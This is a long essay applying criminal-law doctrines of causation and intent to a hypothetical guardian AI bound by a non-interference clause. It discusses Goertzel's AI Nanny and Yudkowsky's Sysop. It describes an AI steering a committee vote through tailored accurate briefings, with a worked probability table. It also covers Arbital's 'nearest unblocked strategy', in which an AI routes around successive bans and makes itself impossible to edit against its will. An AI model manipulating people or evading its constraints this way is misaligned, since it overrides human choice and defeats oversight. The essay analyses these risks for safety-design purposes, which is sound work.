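# Why legal rules on acting through other people may fail for a superhumanly persuasive guardian AI

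## A guardian AI that must not interfere, and how law treats acting through others

A guardian AI is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than any person, whose only job is to prevent catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic or the release of a dangerous rival AI. It has no general authority to govern. People drawn to the idea also tend to want a non-interference clause, requiring the guardian to leave human affairs alone except where it must act to do its job.

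It is unclear how much the clause forbids. A machine that may not close a laboratory can still talk to the people who may, and if they close it because of what the machine told them, the closure might count as their act or as the machine's. Courts have faced the same question about humans for centuries, in cases about poisoners who had an unsuspecting person give the poison, drug suppliers whose customers injected themselves, and people who encouraged a killer. The rules from those cases are an obvious model for the clause, but it is much less clear whether they would work for a machine with superhuman powers of persuasion.

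### Two proposals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called this kind of guardian an "AI Nanny". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he argued that nobody can stop technology from advancing, that its advance lets smaller and smaller groups do more and more damage, and that people are losing the ability to spot the danger in time. He also thought that nobody knew how to build an AI that would reliably carry humanity through the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes radically uncertain. He thought a machine that merely kept order for a while would be much easier to build, so he suggested building that one first and using the extra time it provided.

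The Nanny in his sketch is about as far above humans as humans are above apes, a gap he calls not too dramatic. It has access to surveillance systems worldwide and controls a vast force of robots. Its explicit goals are to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, block technologies that would threaten its other goals, and hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It has strong inhibitions against rewriting its goals, rapidly making itself smarter, and taking actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew beforehand. A later journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, adds the option of a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

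Abolishing scarcity is closer to governing than to preventing catastrophe, so the Nanny is only loosely a guardian. Ten years earlier, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) had imagined a guardian with more power but fewer tasks. In his "Sysop Scenario" (short for "system operator"), a single benevolent superintelligence becomes something like the operating system of the solar system, and people live much as they please. The Sysop intervenes if somebody tries to create a conscious being in order to abuse it.

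Yudkowsky preferred one such system to many independent ones for two reasons. Among many AIs, an aggressor would eventually appear. And if defences proved stronger than weapons, a tyrant could torture captives behind walls that nobody could breach. He hoped the Sysop would otherwise be "utterly unobtrusive". People who disliked interference could do anything they wanted with the matter they controlled, and would see an error message only if they tried to do something like turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house. In a footnote he wrote that omnipotence "does not imply meddlesomeness". All this was his guess at what a benevolent AI would choose, since he did not think its programmers would get to decide.

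Goertzel and Yudkowsky both saw the appeal of a non-interference clause, though neither sketch contains a strict one. Goertzel admitted that he hated bosses, bureaucracies and anything else that restricted his freedom, and he defended the Nanny as people defend government, as something offensive that human nature makes necessary. He pointed out that a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with this much power would have to settle "not only the future, but how much of the future should be decided". A simpler reason for such a clause is political, since people who disagree about almost everything might still accept a machine that stops pandemics, provided it takes no side in their other disputes.

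Such a clause would be hard to write. Goertzel conceded that specifying the Nanny's goals precisely is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and proposed giving it another goal of staying open to the suggestion that it had misread its other goals. *Nanny AI*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, reports a more pessimistic view from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Defining interference is surely one of those problems.

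### Which human acts count as the guardian's

If the non-interference clause covers only what the guardian does with its own equipment, such as its robots or its access to locks and networks, it protects very little, because the guardian may still talk anyone into anything. If the clause covers every human act that the guardian's words helped to bring about, even a proper warning breaches it, because people who hear a warning change budgets, election campaigns and holiday plans that lie well outside the guardian's mandate.

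So the clause needs a rule of attribution, which is a rule for deciding when an outcome counts as a particular party's doing. Attributing too little of what humans do to the guardian (under-attribution) leaves it free to govern by proxy, while attributing too much (over-attribution) leaves it unable to speak.

Goertzel's majority inhibition shows this problem on a small scale. It rules out results that a strong majority would oppose, but what a majority opposes depends partly on what people have heard and who told them. A machine that talks to everyone could satisfy the inhibition by persuading people not to oppose its plan, without changing the plan.

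The influencer is the one who shapes another's conduct, and the intermediary is the person who then performs the act. Criminal law has at least four doctrines for assigning responsibility between them. The clause would borrow the tests from these doctrines but not the punishments, so the guardian would not be put on trial. Coco (2026) explains in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that the dominant view in that field rejects the criminal responsibility of AI systems and keeps it with the humans who develop, deploy or operate them. One reason is that every existing form of liability needs some mental state such as intent or recklessness. The clause would also apply the tests in advance, to tell the guardian what it may do, whereas a court applies them to past acts.

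### Acting through someone who does not know, or cannot refuse

Innocent agency is the simplest of the four. Under this common-law doctrine, a person who commits a crime through an innocent person is the principal offender, as if he had committed it himself. The intermediary may be a small child, insane, or merely mistaken. If someone points at a stranger's coat and asks an unsuspecting friend to fetch "my coat", only the person who asked is guilty of theft.

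Saunders and Archer, an English case from the 1570s, is a grimmer example. As criminal-law textbooks usually tell it, John Saunders wanted to be rid of his wife, and Archer advised him to use poison and got it for him. Saunders gave his wife a roasted apple with arsenic in it. She ate a little and gave the rest to their three-year-old daughter. Saunders protested feebly, but he was afraid of giving himself away, and he watched the child eat it. She died. The judges held Saunders guilty of murdering his daughter, although her mother had given her the apple. The mother did not know it was poisoned, so her act did not shield him. The judges would not treat Archer as an accessory to the child's killing because he had advised only the killing of the wife.

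The doctrine depends on what the intermediary knows, and it extends easily to newer cases. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to people whom AI agents hire for errands through online platforms, and concludes that a worker's liability probably depends on whether he knew the errand's purpose.

Civil-law countries, whose law rests on codes in the Roman tradition, reach similar results with a different test. Under their doctrine of perpetration through another, in German *mittelbare Täterschaft*, the question is whether the influencer controlled events so much that the intermediary served as his instrument. He typically does this through deception, threats or the exploitation of a mental illness. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, also recognises perpetration through another person, which Coco lists separately from instigating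 a crime and from aiding one.

One of Coco's scenarios involves acting through other people, whatever a court might call it. A cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and refugee shelters for military targets. The enemy's unsuspecting forces then deploy the system and strike civilians. They carry out the attack, but the specialist intended the deaths and controlled what the forces believed they were attacking.

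The common-law doctrine of innocent agency and the civil-law test of control will mostly give the same result when the intermediary has been deceived. They can give different results when the intermediary is guilty too. Innocent agency then cannot apply, because it requires an innocent intermediary, but a test of control might still cover the influencer, and German courts have sometimes held that it does.

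### When the last person's choice breaks the chain

Most persuasion involves no trick or threat. The person persuaded knows what he is doing and could refuse. Common-law courts address this situation with the doctrine of the intervening act (*novus actus interveniens*), under which another person's later act can break the causal link between an earlier act and the harm.

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic statement of the rule in *Causation in the Law*. The "free, deliberate, and informed intervention of a second person" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, provided that the second intends to exploit the situation the first created and the two are not acting in concert. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in the criminal courts, explains the theory behind this rule, called the autonomy doctrine. Under this doctrine, only the last person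 to make a free choice in the matter, together with any accomplices, is responsible for the result.

A "free" act must be voluntary, which here means that the person could have declined and that no force, threat or comparable pressure drove him to it. A shopkeeper who empties the till at gunpoint moves his own arms and may think clearly, but he does not act voluntarily in this sense.

Glanville Williams, an English criminal lawyer, built on the formula in a 1989 article and set out the conditions. The later actor replaces the earlier one as the responsible party if he is old enough to answer for himself, sane, fully aware of what he is doing, and not frightened or otherwise put under strain by the earlier actor. Williams knew that human behaviour has causes and that people study them. The autonomy doctrine is a rule for assigning responsibility and not, he said, "a scientific theory about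 the universe". He accepted that one person's urging may make another's act very much more likely, but denied that it causes the act in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil.

That sentence about the kettle matters a great deal for a guardian AI, and it is good law in England. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, relied on Williams and on Hart and Honoré in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Marco Bosque had told Kennedy that he wanted "a bit to make him sleep". *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a case note in a criminal law journal, reports that Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. Bosque injected himself and handed back the empty syringe, and Kennedy left the room. Bosque then appeared to stop breathing and was dead by the time the hospital examined him. In November 1997 the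 Central Criminal Court sentenced Kennedy to five years for manslaughter, according to the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Kennedy*.

Ten years later the Lords quashed that conviction. The Court of Appeal had asked them when it is right to convict a supplier of manslaughter if the person supplied then takes the drug freely and voluntarily and dies of it. They replied: "In the case of a fully-informed and responsible adult, never." Bosque had a choice, knowing the facts, whether to inject himself or not. Kennedy had neither administered the heroin nor caused Bosque to take it. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading speech, said that the law treats informed adults of sound mind as "autonomous beings able to make their own decisions how they will act", and he called the principle "fundamental and not controversial". (*Novus Actus and Beyond* does find it controversial, not least because a man craving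 his next dose makes an odd model of free choice.)

The Lords left one exception, which is that the survivor can be guilty if two people act together so closely that they administer the drug jointly. Later decisions give some idea of how close that must be. In *R v Keen* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed the manslaughter conviction of a woman who had bought heroin together with the man who died, found the syringes and helped to prepare the drug. He had loaded his own syringe and injected himself. The judges compared her with a man named Byram, who had supplied the heroin, drawn it into the syringe, found a vein in the other man's arm and laid the needle against the skin, leaving him only to press the plunger. Byram's conviction was also quashed, because he had pleaded guilty on a mistaken view of the law, but the judges in his case thought that a jury could have found joint administration.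 So supplying and preparing the drug and syringe is not enough, and the exception begins somewhere around helping with the injection itself.

Kennedy's case also shows the difference between attribution and foreseeability, which are easy to confuse. An outcome is foreseeable if the person whose conduct led to it could reasonably have expected it. Someone who leaves a bicycle unlocked outside a busy station all day can expect it to be stolen, but the theft is still the thief's act. Kennedy not only could have expected Bosque's injection but had prepared the syringe for it, and the Lords still held that he did not cause it.

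Foreseeability does settle some other cases, mostly those in which an attacker forces the victim to react somehow. In *Roberts*, a young woman jumped from a moving car to escape the driver's advances. The court held the driver responsible for her injuries because he could have foreseen her reaction. Only a reaction too "daft" to foresee would have broken the chain of causation.

### Helping and encouraging

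If Williams is right about the kettle, a person who talks a competent adult into murder has not caused the death. The law still holds him liable as an accessory, under the last of the four doctrines. On the autonomy theory, the law needs this doctrine because the principal's free choice breaks the causal link between the persuader and the death. But it covers only influence that amounts to aiding, abetting, counselling or procuring.

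In English law the rule rests on an Act of 1861, which allows a court to try an accessory as if he were the principal offender. According to Krook, the accessory must have encouraged or assisted the principal, and must have intended to do so, knowing the facts that make the principal's act a crime. Very little encouragement is needed. In *R v Giannetto* (1997) the court discussed a husband who hears that another man means to kill his wife and answers "oh goody", which would be enough.

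Intent can be direct or oblique. Direct intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome, as when a man turns up the heating to warm a room. Oblique intent means acting while knowing that an outcome is virtually certain to follow, whether or not one wants it. If the man knows that the heating will increase his gas bill, he obliquely intends the increase, even though he doesn't want it. International criminal law has a similar idea. Coco reports the argument that a person can be responsible when he knows that a criminal consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", for instance after deploying an AI system in surroundings where it will predictably fail. The weight given to oblique intent varies between offences and legal systems.

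Accessory liability is an awkward fit for a guardian AI because it applies only when the act being encouraged is itself a wrong. Encouraging a murder is a crime because murder is a crime, but encouraging a town council to cut its library budget is politics, however effective the encouragement and however clear the intent. A non-interference clause is mainly meant to protect lawful decisions like the council's, which people have a right to make for themselves.

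### A committee of nine

Suppose a guardian AI may warn of catastrophes but may not decide research policy. In the country where it operates, a committee of nine people will vote on whether to close a lawful research programme. Five votes decide the matter, and only the committee has the authority to decide it. The programme threatens no catastrophe that would bring it within the guardian's mandate, but closing it would slightly lower the chance of catastrophe. Because the guardian's objective is to keep that chance as low as possible, the objective favours closure. Committee members may ask the guardian questions, and it may answer them.

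Some ways of getting to five votes are easy to classify if we read the clause by analogy with the legal tests and ignore that closing the programme is not a crime. If the guardian forges an accident report and the members believe it, they are like Saunders's wife with the apple, and the closure is the guardian's doing. If it threatens to publish a member's medical records unless she votes for closure, her vote is not voluntary and does not count as hers alone.

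Now suppose it does neither. It predicts what would persuade each of the nine members and writes each a tailored briefing in which every statement is accurate and no material fact is missing. The members are adults of sound mind who know what they are voting on, and nobody has pressured them. They vote five to four to close the programme. The guardian foresaw this result and wrote the briefings to get it. Accessory liability does not apply because the members have committed no wrong, and under Hart and Honoré's formula the decision is the committee's own.

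## The case that these doctrines assume roughly equal parties

In the committee example the guardian gets the result it wanted, but that result does not count as its doing under any of the four doctrines. One explanation is that judges and scholars developed these doctrines for people influencing other people, and people do not differ greatly in how well they can predict or persuade one another. On this view the doctrines contain a parity assumption, an unstated premise that influencer and intermediary have roughly similar powers of prediction and persuasion. Neither Lord Bingham nor Hart and Honoré stated this premise. It is an inference from how the tests work, and each test needs its own argument.

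The assumption that the parties are roughly equal is mostly true among humans. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, a study of persuasion by AI, recall that Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but his readers demanded food safety standards instead. Sinclair said he had aimed for the public's heart "and by accident hit it in the stomach". Burtell and Woodside also point out that people have had thousands of years to learn one another's worst failings and to build laws, norms and markets around them. People have not had that long to do the same for persuasive machines.

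Glanville Williams's remark about the kettle is easier to accept if persuaders are all as incompetent as Sinclair. But it would be unfair to say that it rests on their incompetence, because Williams granted that urging can make an act very much more likely. The legal commentary *Causing trouble* (2007) reproduces, from the judgment in Kennedy's case, his other reason for denying that the persuader causes the act. If instigators caused crimes, they would be principals, and the division between principals and accessories would vanish. That is a good reason in criminal law, but a non-interference clause binds only the guardian and punishes nobody, so it has no such division to protect. Anyone who borrows the rule for the clause needs a different reason for it.

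### Looking for a defect in the person persuaded

In Kennedy's case Lord Bingham listed the situations in which the law does not automatically assume free choice. They involve the young, people who for some other reason are not fully responsible for their actions, the vulnerable, duress, necessity, deception and mistake. Each item describes a problem with the person who acts or with his situation, and none concerns how persuasive the influencer is. So no matter who has been talking to her, the law would treat a committee member who is adult, healthy, well informed and calm as choosing freely.

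Everyone is vulnerable next to a superhuman persuader. If a court reads the word "vulnerable" that broadly, no vote that follows a conversation with the guardian is voluntary, and the court can no longer use the test to distinguish between those votes.

*R v Field* shows how hard judges will look for a defect when they are sure who is to blame. *Novus Actus and Beyond* recounts that Field had convinced a man of his affection and knew he stood to inherit under the man's will. For months, Field secretly gave the man prescription drugs to make him think he was losing his mind and kill himself. When Field realised the man would not do so, he decided the man should drink himself to death, and one evening encouraged him to drink a great deal of whisky. The alcohol, together with a sedative the man had also taken, killed him.

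Field's victim knew that he was drinking whisky and roughly how strong it was. The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that it could treat Field's giving him the drink as a cause of death unless the man knew that Field meant it to kill him. The Court of Appeal agreed, comparing the man to a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a false friend has promised to rescue him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* objects that the swimmer's risk depends on the friend's intentions, while whisky is equally dangerous whoever pours it. Both the objection and the verdict are convincing. Field was responsible mainly because of his long campaign against the man's sanity, but the judges were asking whether the man's last decision was free, deliberate and informed, so they had to find a gap in his knowledge.

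By the same reasoning, a committee member who doesn't know that the guardian favours closure may be casting an uninformed vote. This would limit the guardian, but only weakly, because it could begin every briefing by admitting that it favours closure and has chosen its words accordingly. The member would then know about the guardian's preference, but the briefing may lose little of its force.

Definitions of manipulation tend to have the same focus. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, collects several, including one on which manipulation "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". He defines the kind that concerns him by two features. It is hidden, and it exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. He also recognizes that knowledge can be unequal. A cafeteria owner who puts the salad in front of the dessert will sway some customers,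 but an AI system can in effect rearrange the cafeteria for each person, using more information about that person's habits than she has herself. Even so, an accurate briefing that appeals to a member's judgment may have neither feature if the guardian is open about what it is doing.

*Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, a paper on how criminal courts find facts, suggests an even more literal assumption of parity. It argues that courts implicitly treat culpable acts as free in a sense that makes them unpredictable, so that a free act cannot have a probability. Most theorists of free will would reject this, since they think people can predict free acts with at least some confidence. But if the paper is right about courts, they count an act as free only if no influencer could have planned on it. If a machine assigned accurate probabilities to votes, a court would have to deny that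 the votes were free or stop requiring free acts to be unpredictable.

### Foresight without bad luck

Lawyers use foreseeability to limit responsibility because people predict badly. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond*, the requirement protects people from being held responsible for sheer bad luck. If people couldn't be expected to foresee a harm from their conduct, its possibility gave them no reason to hold back.

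In *Wallace*, a recent English case, a woman poured acid over a former lover as he slept. He spent six months in an induced coma and woke to constant pain and worsening disability. He later went to Belgium, where doctors ended his life at his request. The Court of Appeal said the jury should ask whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable at the time of the attack, and it seems to have expected a yes. The jury convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the suicide was foreseeable because no one, including the attacker, could have known how he would bear his injuries.

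If courts judged foreseeability by what a near-perfect predictor like the guardian can foresee, they would exclude almost nothing from liability. Using what a reasonable human could foresee would instead exclude exactly the results that take superhuman prediction to achieve. Imagining a reasonable person with the guardian's special knowledge would not solve the problem, because that person would foresee nearly everything too.

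Legal writers discuss a man who hopes to inherit from his uncle and suggests that the uncle take a cruise, hoping the ship will sink. It does, but hardly anyone wants to call this murder. *Novus Actus and Beyond* explains that nobody can realistically see the suggestion as part of a project to kill the uncle. We think the suggestion harmless because we know roughly how much a nephew can know about ships. An adviser who knew which ship would sink, and when, could kill someone by recommending the same cruise in the same words.

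Courts also say that intended consequences are never too remote. Someone who tries to bring about a forbidden result cannot escape liability because it happened in an unexpected way. The guardian's liability therefore depends heavily on which results it intends.

### What a good predictor intends

The House of Lords set English law's modern rule on oblique intent in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface. The baby's skull fractured and he died. The prosecution accepted that the father had not wanted to seriously hurt the baby. The trial judge told the jury that it could still convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

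The Lords thought this too broad and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. When a defendant may not have wanted the result, the jury must be sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain and that he knew it. Lord Steyn summarised the effect as "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result".

Lord Steyn and his colleagues had inherited confused case law on what a murderer must foresee. In 1960 the House of Lords had treated a driver who killed a policeman clinging to his car as having foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen, and Parliament reversed that part of the ruling in 1967. In *Hyam*, a woman burned down her rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three of the five judges upheld her murder conviction, but they could not agree on whether she had to foresee death or serious injury as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious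 risk. Lord Steyn concluded that a test of virtual certainty was "pitched at the right level of foresight".

It probably is for human beings. We are seldom virtually certain of what will happen several steps ahead, especially when it depends on other people. Lord Steyn noted that his test might not cover a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team, because the terrorist would not foresee that death as a virtual certainty. If the terrorist could predict the team's every movement, planting the same bomb in the same place might count as intending the death.

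Suppose the guardian warns that a faulty laboratory freezer is about to release a deadly virus, and that giving this warning is clearly within its mandate. The guardian foresees with near certainty that, as a result, the laboratory's director will resign, the town's hotels will lose their summer bookings and the governing party will lose a seat. Under a strict version of the rule in *Woollin*, it intends all three outcomes.

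English law may not be quite so strict. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that *Woollin* had not yet made foresight of virtual certainty a definition of intent, according to a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. A jury may find intent from such foresight but doesn't have to, so it can avoid an absurd result when it looks back at a single event. The guardian has no jury to exercise that discretion, and it has to apply its clause before it speaks, perhaps thousands of times a day.

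The obvious alternative is to count only direct intent, so that the guardian is responsible only for results it acts to bring about. This would cover the committee example in the previous section, where the guardian wrote its briefings to get the programme closed. But suppose its purpose is to answer the members' questions, which it is allowed to do, and thousands of accurate answers would serve that purpose equally well. It has to send one of them, and it sends the one that leads to closure. It can then say that its purpose was to answer the question and that the closure was a welcome side effect.

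A human adviser might try the same excuse, but if his answers always suited him, a court could infer his real purpose. To draw that inference about the guardian, a court would need a definition of purpose precise enough to separate the reason for answering from the reason for choosing this particular answer, and it is not obvious that anyone can supply one.

### How nine free votes become predictable

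A calculation with invented figures shows how much the guardian could do with accurate messages alone. Each of the nine committee members starts with a 50% chance of voting to close the programme. The guardian can choose from many messages to send each member, all true and complete. The messages differ in order, emphasis and choice of comparison, and each would change that member's chance of voting to close by a different amount.

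The simplest way to model these shifts uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. At 50% the log-odds are 0. If the shifts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, true messages favour neither side on average, and a message one standard deviation above the mean raises a member's chance of a yes from 50% to about 62%.

Someone who sends each member a randomly chosen true message does not shift the vote. The guardian considers n messages for each member, predicts the effect of each, and sends the one most favourable to closure. On average, the best of ten draws from a bell curve lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 lies 3.85 above it. Multiplying this distance by 0.5 gives the shift, x, and the member's chance of voting yes is then about 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The chance of a majority is the chance that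 at least five of nine independent votes are yes.

| True messages considered per member | Average shift in log-odds | Chance that a member votes to close | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 68% | 88% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 78% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 87% | 99.7% |

Searching through 10,000 messages instead of ten increases the shift only two and a half times. The guardian never gets complete control of anyone, and even then each member has about a one in eight chance of voting to keep the programme open. But because the guardian doesn't need every vote, the result of the meeting is nearly certain. A court that examined the members one by one would still find that each of the nine had a real chance of voting the other way.

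The model assumes that the votes are independent and that the guardian predicts each member's reaction to each message exactly, but either assumption could be wrong. If all nine members always voted alike, the chance of winning a majority would equal the chance of winning over one member, which is 87% with 10,000 messages. If the guardian's predictions had a correlation of only 0.5 with the members' real reactions, 10,000 messages would give it about a 72% chance of winning over each member and about a 92% chance of winning a majority.

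The bell curve may also overstate how persuasive the best true messages are. And members who compared their briefings might notice that they had received different ones. So the calculation proves nothing about real committees, and only experiments can show how large such effects are. It does show that a persuader can make a group decision nearly certain without lying to anyone and without making any one person's vote nearly certain.

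### Whether the votes still belong to the members

Even if the members reason well from what they read, it is unclear whether they are responsible for the result when another party arranged their reasons. Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. The best-known version is Derk Pereboom's. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) sets out its four cases.

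In all four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to guarantee the decision. In the second, neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world, where earlier causes settle every event.

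In each case, Plum meets the usual conditions for responsibility. He acts from his own character, endorses his motives, responds to reasons and can grasp moral reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that determinism therefore rules out the kind of responsibility at issue.

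This conclusion is too broad to help a court or anyone drafting a non-interference clause. If the committee members are not responsible because something beyond their control determined their votes, then in a deterministic world they would not be responsible even if they had never heard of the guardian. A non-interference clause must distinguish the guardian's influence from everything else that shapes a vote.

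Philosophers who resist Pereboom either accept that Plum is responsible even when the neuroscientists manipulate him, or look for a relevant difference between the cases. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, defends those who say the difference is bypassing. On their view, a manipulated person may lack responsibility when he acts on attitudes he acquired in a way that bypassed his capacity to assess and revise his values. Bypassing alone is not enough to remove responsibility, because it is probably common in ordinary life.

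Alfred Mele, whose version De Marco discusses most, describes a much more drastic loss of control. A sudden process replaces someone's values without his consent, and he then does something his old, long-held values would have ruled out even wanting to do. He either cannot bring himself to do otherwise or could do so only because of other implanted values. The committee members, by contrast, keep their values, weigh accurate information and could vote no, so on Mele's view they remain responsible.

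Buckareff's own argument does not change this, because he limits it to direct intervention in the brain. He holds that Plum doesn't act intentionally at all when the neuroscientists press the button, because the causal path to Plum's decision runs through the intention of someone else who can guarantee the outcome. The guardian comes close to guaranteeing the committee's decision, but it does so through nine people's reading and thinking.

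De Marco also repeats an example of Mele's. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months. A manipulator uses subliminal messages to give him a resistible urge about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating a snack depends on whether the urge arose normally or came from the manipulator. This seems right, but if the days are independent, the manipulator has a better than 99.9% chance of making Carl break his promise at least once. So Carl can be responsible for every snack even though the broken promise is very much the manipulator's doing.

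Suppose, similarly, that a clerk with no opinion about the research programme sends each committee member an accurate briefing chosen at random, and happens to pick the same nine briefings that the guardian would have sent. The members read the same words, reason in the same way and vote to close. If they know in both cases who is writing to them and why, they are equally free and well informed in both. A test that examines only the members must therefore give the same result, even though the guardian steered the vote and the clerk did not interfere.

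The philosophy of manipulation thus mostly supports the courts' view that an informed adult's decision is her own. It gives much less support to the further inference that the decision is not also the influencer's. *Novus Actus and Beyond* traces that inference to philosophers who thought that an act governed by one person's will cannot also be another person's doing. Joel Feinberg, an early critic of Hart and Honoré, thought that an act could belong to both people.

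### Too little or too much

Someone using these tests could draft a narrow non-interference clause that holds the guardian responsible only for what it achieves through lies, threats or the exploitation of people who cannot judge for themselves. The guardian could then send its 10,000-message briefings and expect to win 99.7% of the time without counting as interfering. This is under-attribution, and it could let a patient guardian govern a country through a series of lawful votes.

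The drafter could instead make the clause broad, so that the guardian is responsible for whatever it foresees as nearly certain to follow from its conduct. That would cover the briefings, but it would also cover the honest warning about the freezer, which led to ruined hotels and a lost parliamentary seat. It might even cover silence. Suppose a committee member asks whether similar programmes abroad have had accidents, and the guardian predicts that the programme will close if it answers and stay open if it declines. Either way, it foresees a result outside its mandate, so a clause that attributes this much to the guardian leaves it no permitted act.

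Criminal law offers a partial solution, since it generally holds people responsible for failing to act only if they had a duty to act. If the clause copied this, the guardian could always stay silent. Constant silence would be safe, but it would prevent the guardian from warning anyone, and a guardian that may choose when to be silent still has some influence over the vote. A drafter could also look for a rule between the narrow and the broad one, perhaps by measuring how hard the guardian pushed. Such a rule may exist, but free choice, foreseeability and intent will not supply it in their present form, because each relies on limits that human influencers have and the guardian lacks.

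AI researchers have run into much the same problem with impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. If the penalty covers what other people do, the system has an incentive to interfere with their actions, such as by stopping them from breaking their own vases. Researchers call this clinginess. But a commenter on the forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* pointed out that if the penalty leaves out people's reactions to the system, the system has an incentive "to channel its effects through humans".

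## The case that an optimiser would use whatever the doctrines leave open

An incentive to act through people does little harm unless the system searches for ways to do so. A guardian AI probably would, because it is an optimiser, a system that searches for the plan that best serves its objective. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online AI safety encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, explains what happens when programmers try to control such a system by forbidding bad plans one at a time.

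### How a ban moves the problem

Suppose a system ranks its options by an objective, U, and the top-ranked option, X, is something its programmers do not want. They add a penalty, P, for everything they recognise as X. Whatever made X score highly still counts in U, so the new top-ranked option is likely to be X′, the option most like X that P does not cover.

Just after the change, the system may settle on something harmless because it has not yet found X′. As it becomes more capable, it can consider new options as well as the old ones, so the best permitted option can only get better. Eventually the system finds and chooses X′, the programmers add another penalty, and the process repeats.

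In the committee example, suppose a forged accident report would give the guardian a 99% chance of getting the programme closed, tailored briefings 97%, and ordinary answers 50%. A ban on forgery lowers that chance by only two percentage points, because the guardian can use tailored briefings instead. If it had never thought of tailoring, the same ban would have lowered the chance by 49 points. So how well a ban protects the committee depends on the guardian's best remaining option, and the people who write the ban may not know what that is.

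Arbital illustrates the pattern with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Then it becomes clever enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine. When they penalise every drug on the official schedules, it plans to research a new drug that isn't listed. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do the injecting.

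Once the programmers have ruled out machines as well, the AI plans to pay humans to administer the heroin. The programmers then add a penalty that applies whenever anyone gives people such drugs against their will. So the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. The programmers had drawn their line at consent, much as the House of Lords did in Kennedy's case, which also involved heroin.

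The programmers then penalise persuasion too, and the AI goes back to the landladies. It keeps getting smarter until nobody can edit it against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

### Whether a guardian meets the conditions

Arbital expects this pattern only under three conditions. One is that the system chooses actions for their consequences, or at least runs some search that can land on X′ once X is closed to it. The guardian in the committee example does this, since it prefers whatever keeps the chance of catastrophe lowest. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a design of this kind looks doomed anyway, so sensible people would not build it.)

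Another condition is that the system works in a domain with too many options for anyone to check them all. The committee case meets this condition because nobody can list everything that one might say to the members. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a designer who forbids the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose.

The remaining condition is that nobody has given the system an exact account of what they value. A chess program needs no list of forbidden blunders because its programmers can define checkmate exactly, but nobody can define leaving people alone that exactly. Arbital points out that the single word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules with a hugely complicated shape. "Interfere" is similar. It covers a forged report and excludes a fire alarm, while hints, reminders, warnings and very good briefings fall somewhere in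 between. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems with AI systems that act for their users, reports that current frameworks cannot reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

A definition of interference may require much less than a full account of human values, but the drafter of a non-interference clause still has to say which effects people are entitled to object to, and why. A warning about a laboratory freezer and a campaign against the governing party can both make the party lose a seat, and without doing so the drafter can't explain why only the campaign interferes.

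### Why people do less with the same gaps

Human law is full of gaps, and most people never use them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), a paper that applies the economics and law of contracts to AI, explains this with the example of a worker who is paid a fixed sum for each box she carries across a room. When a vase stands in her path, she walks round the vase even though her contract does not mention it, because breaking it might force her to pay for the damage, lose her job or damage her reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. She also knows that a court would read a duty not to break things into the contract. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase, so it knocks it over.

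The same holds for persuasion. An adviser who realises he could steer a committee by selecting facts cleverly may choose not to, because it is a lot of work, his colleagues would despise him if they found out, and he may think it wrong.

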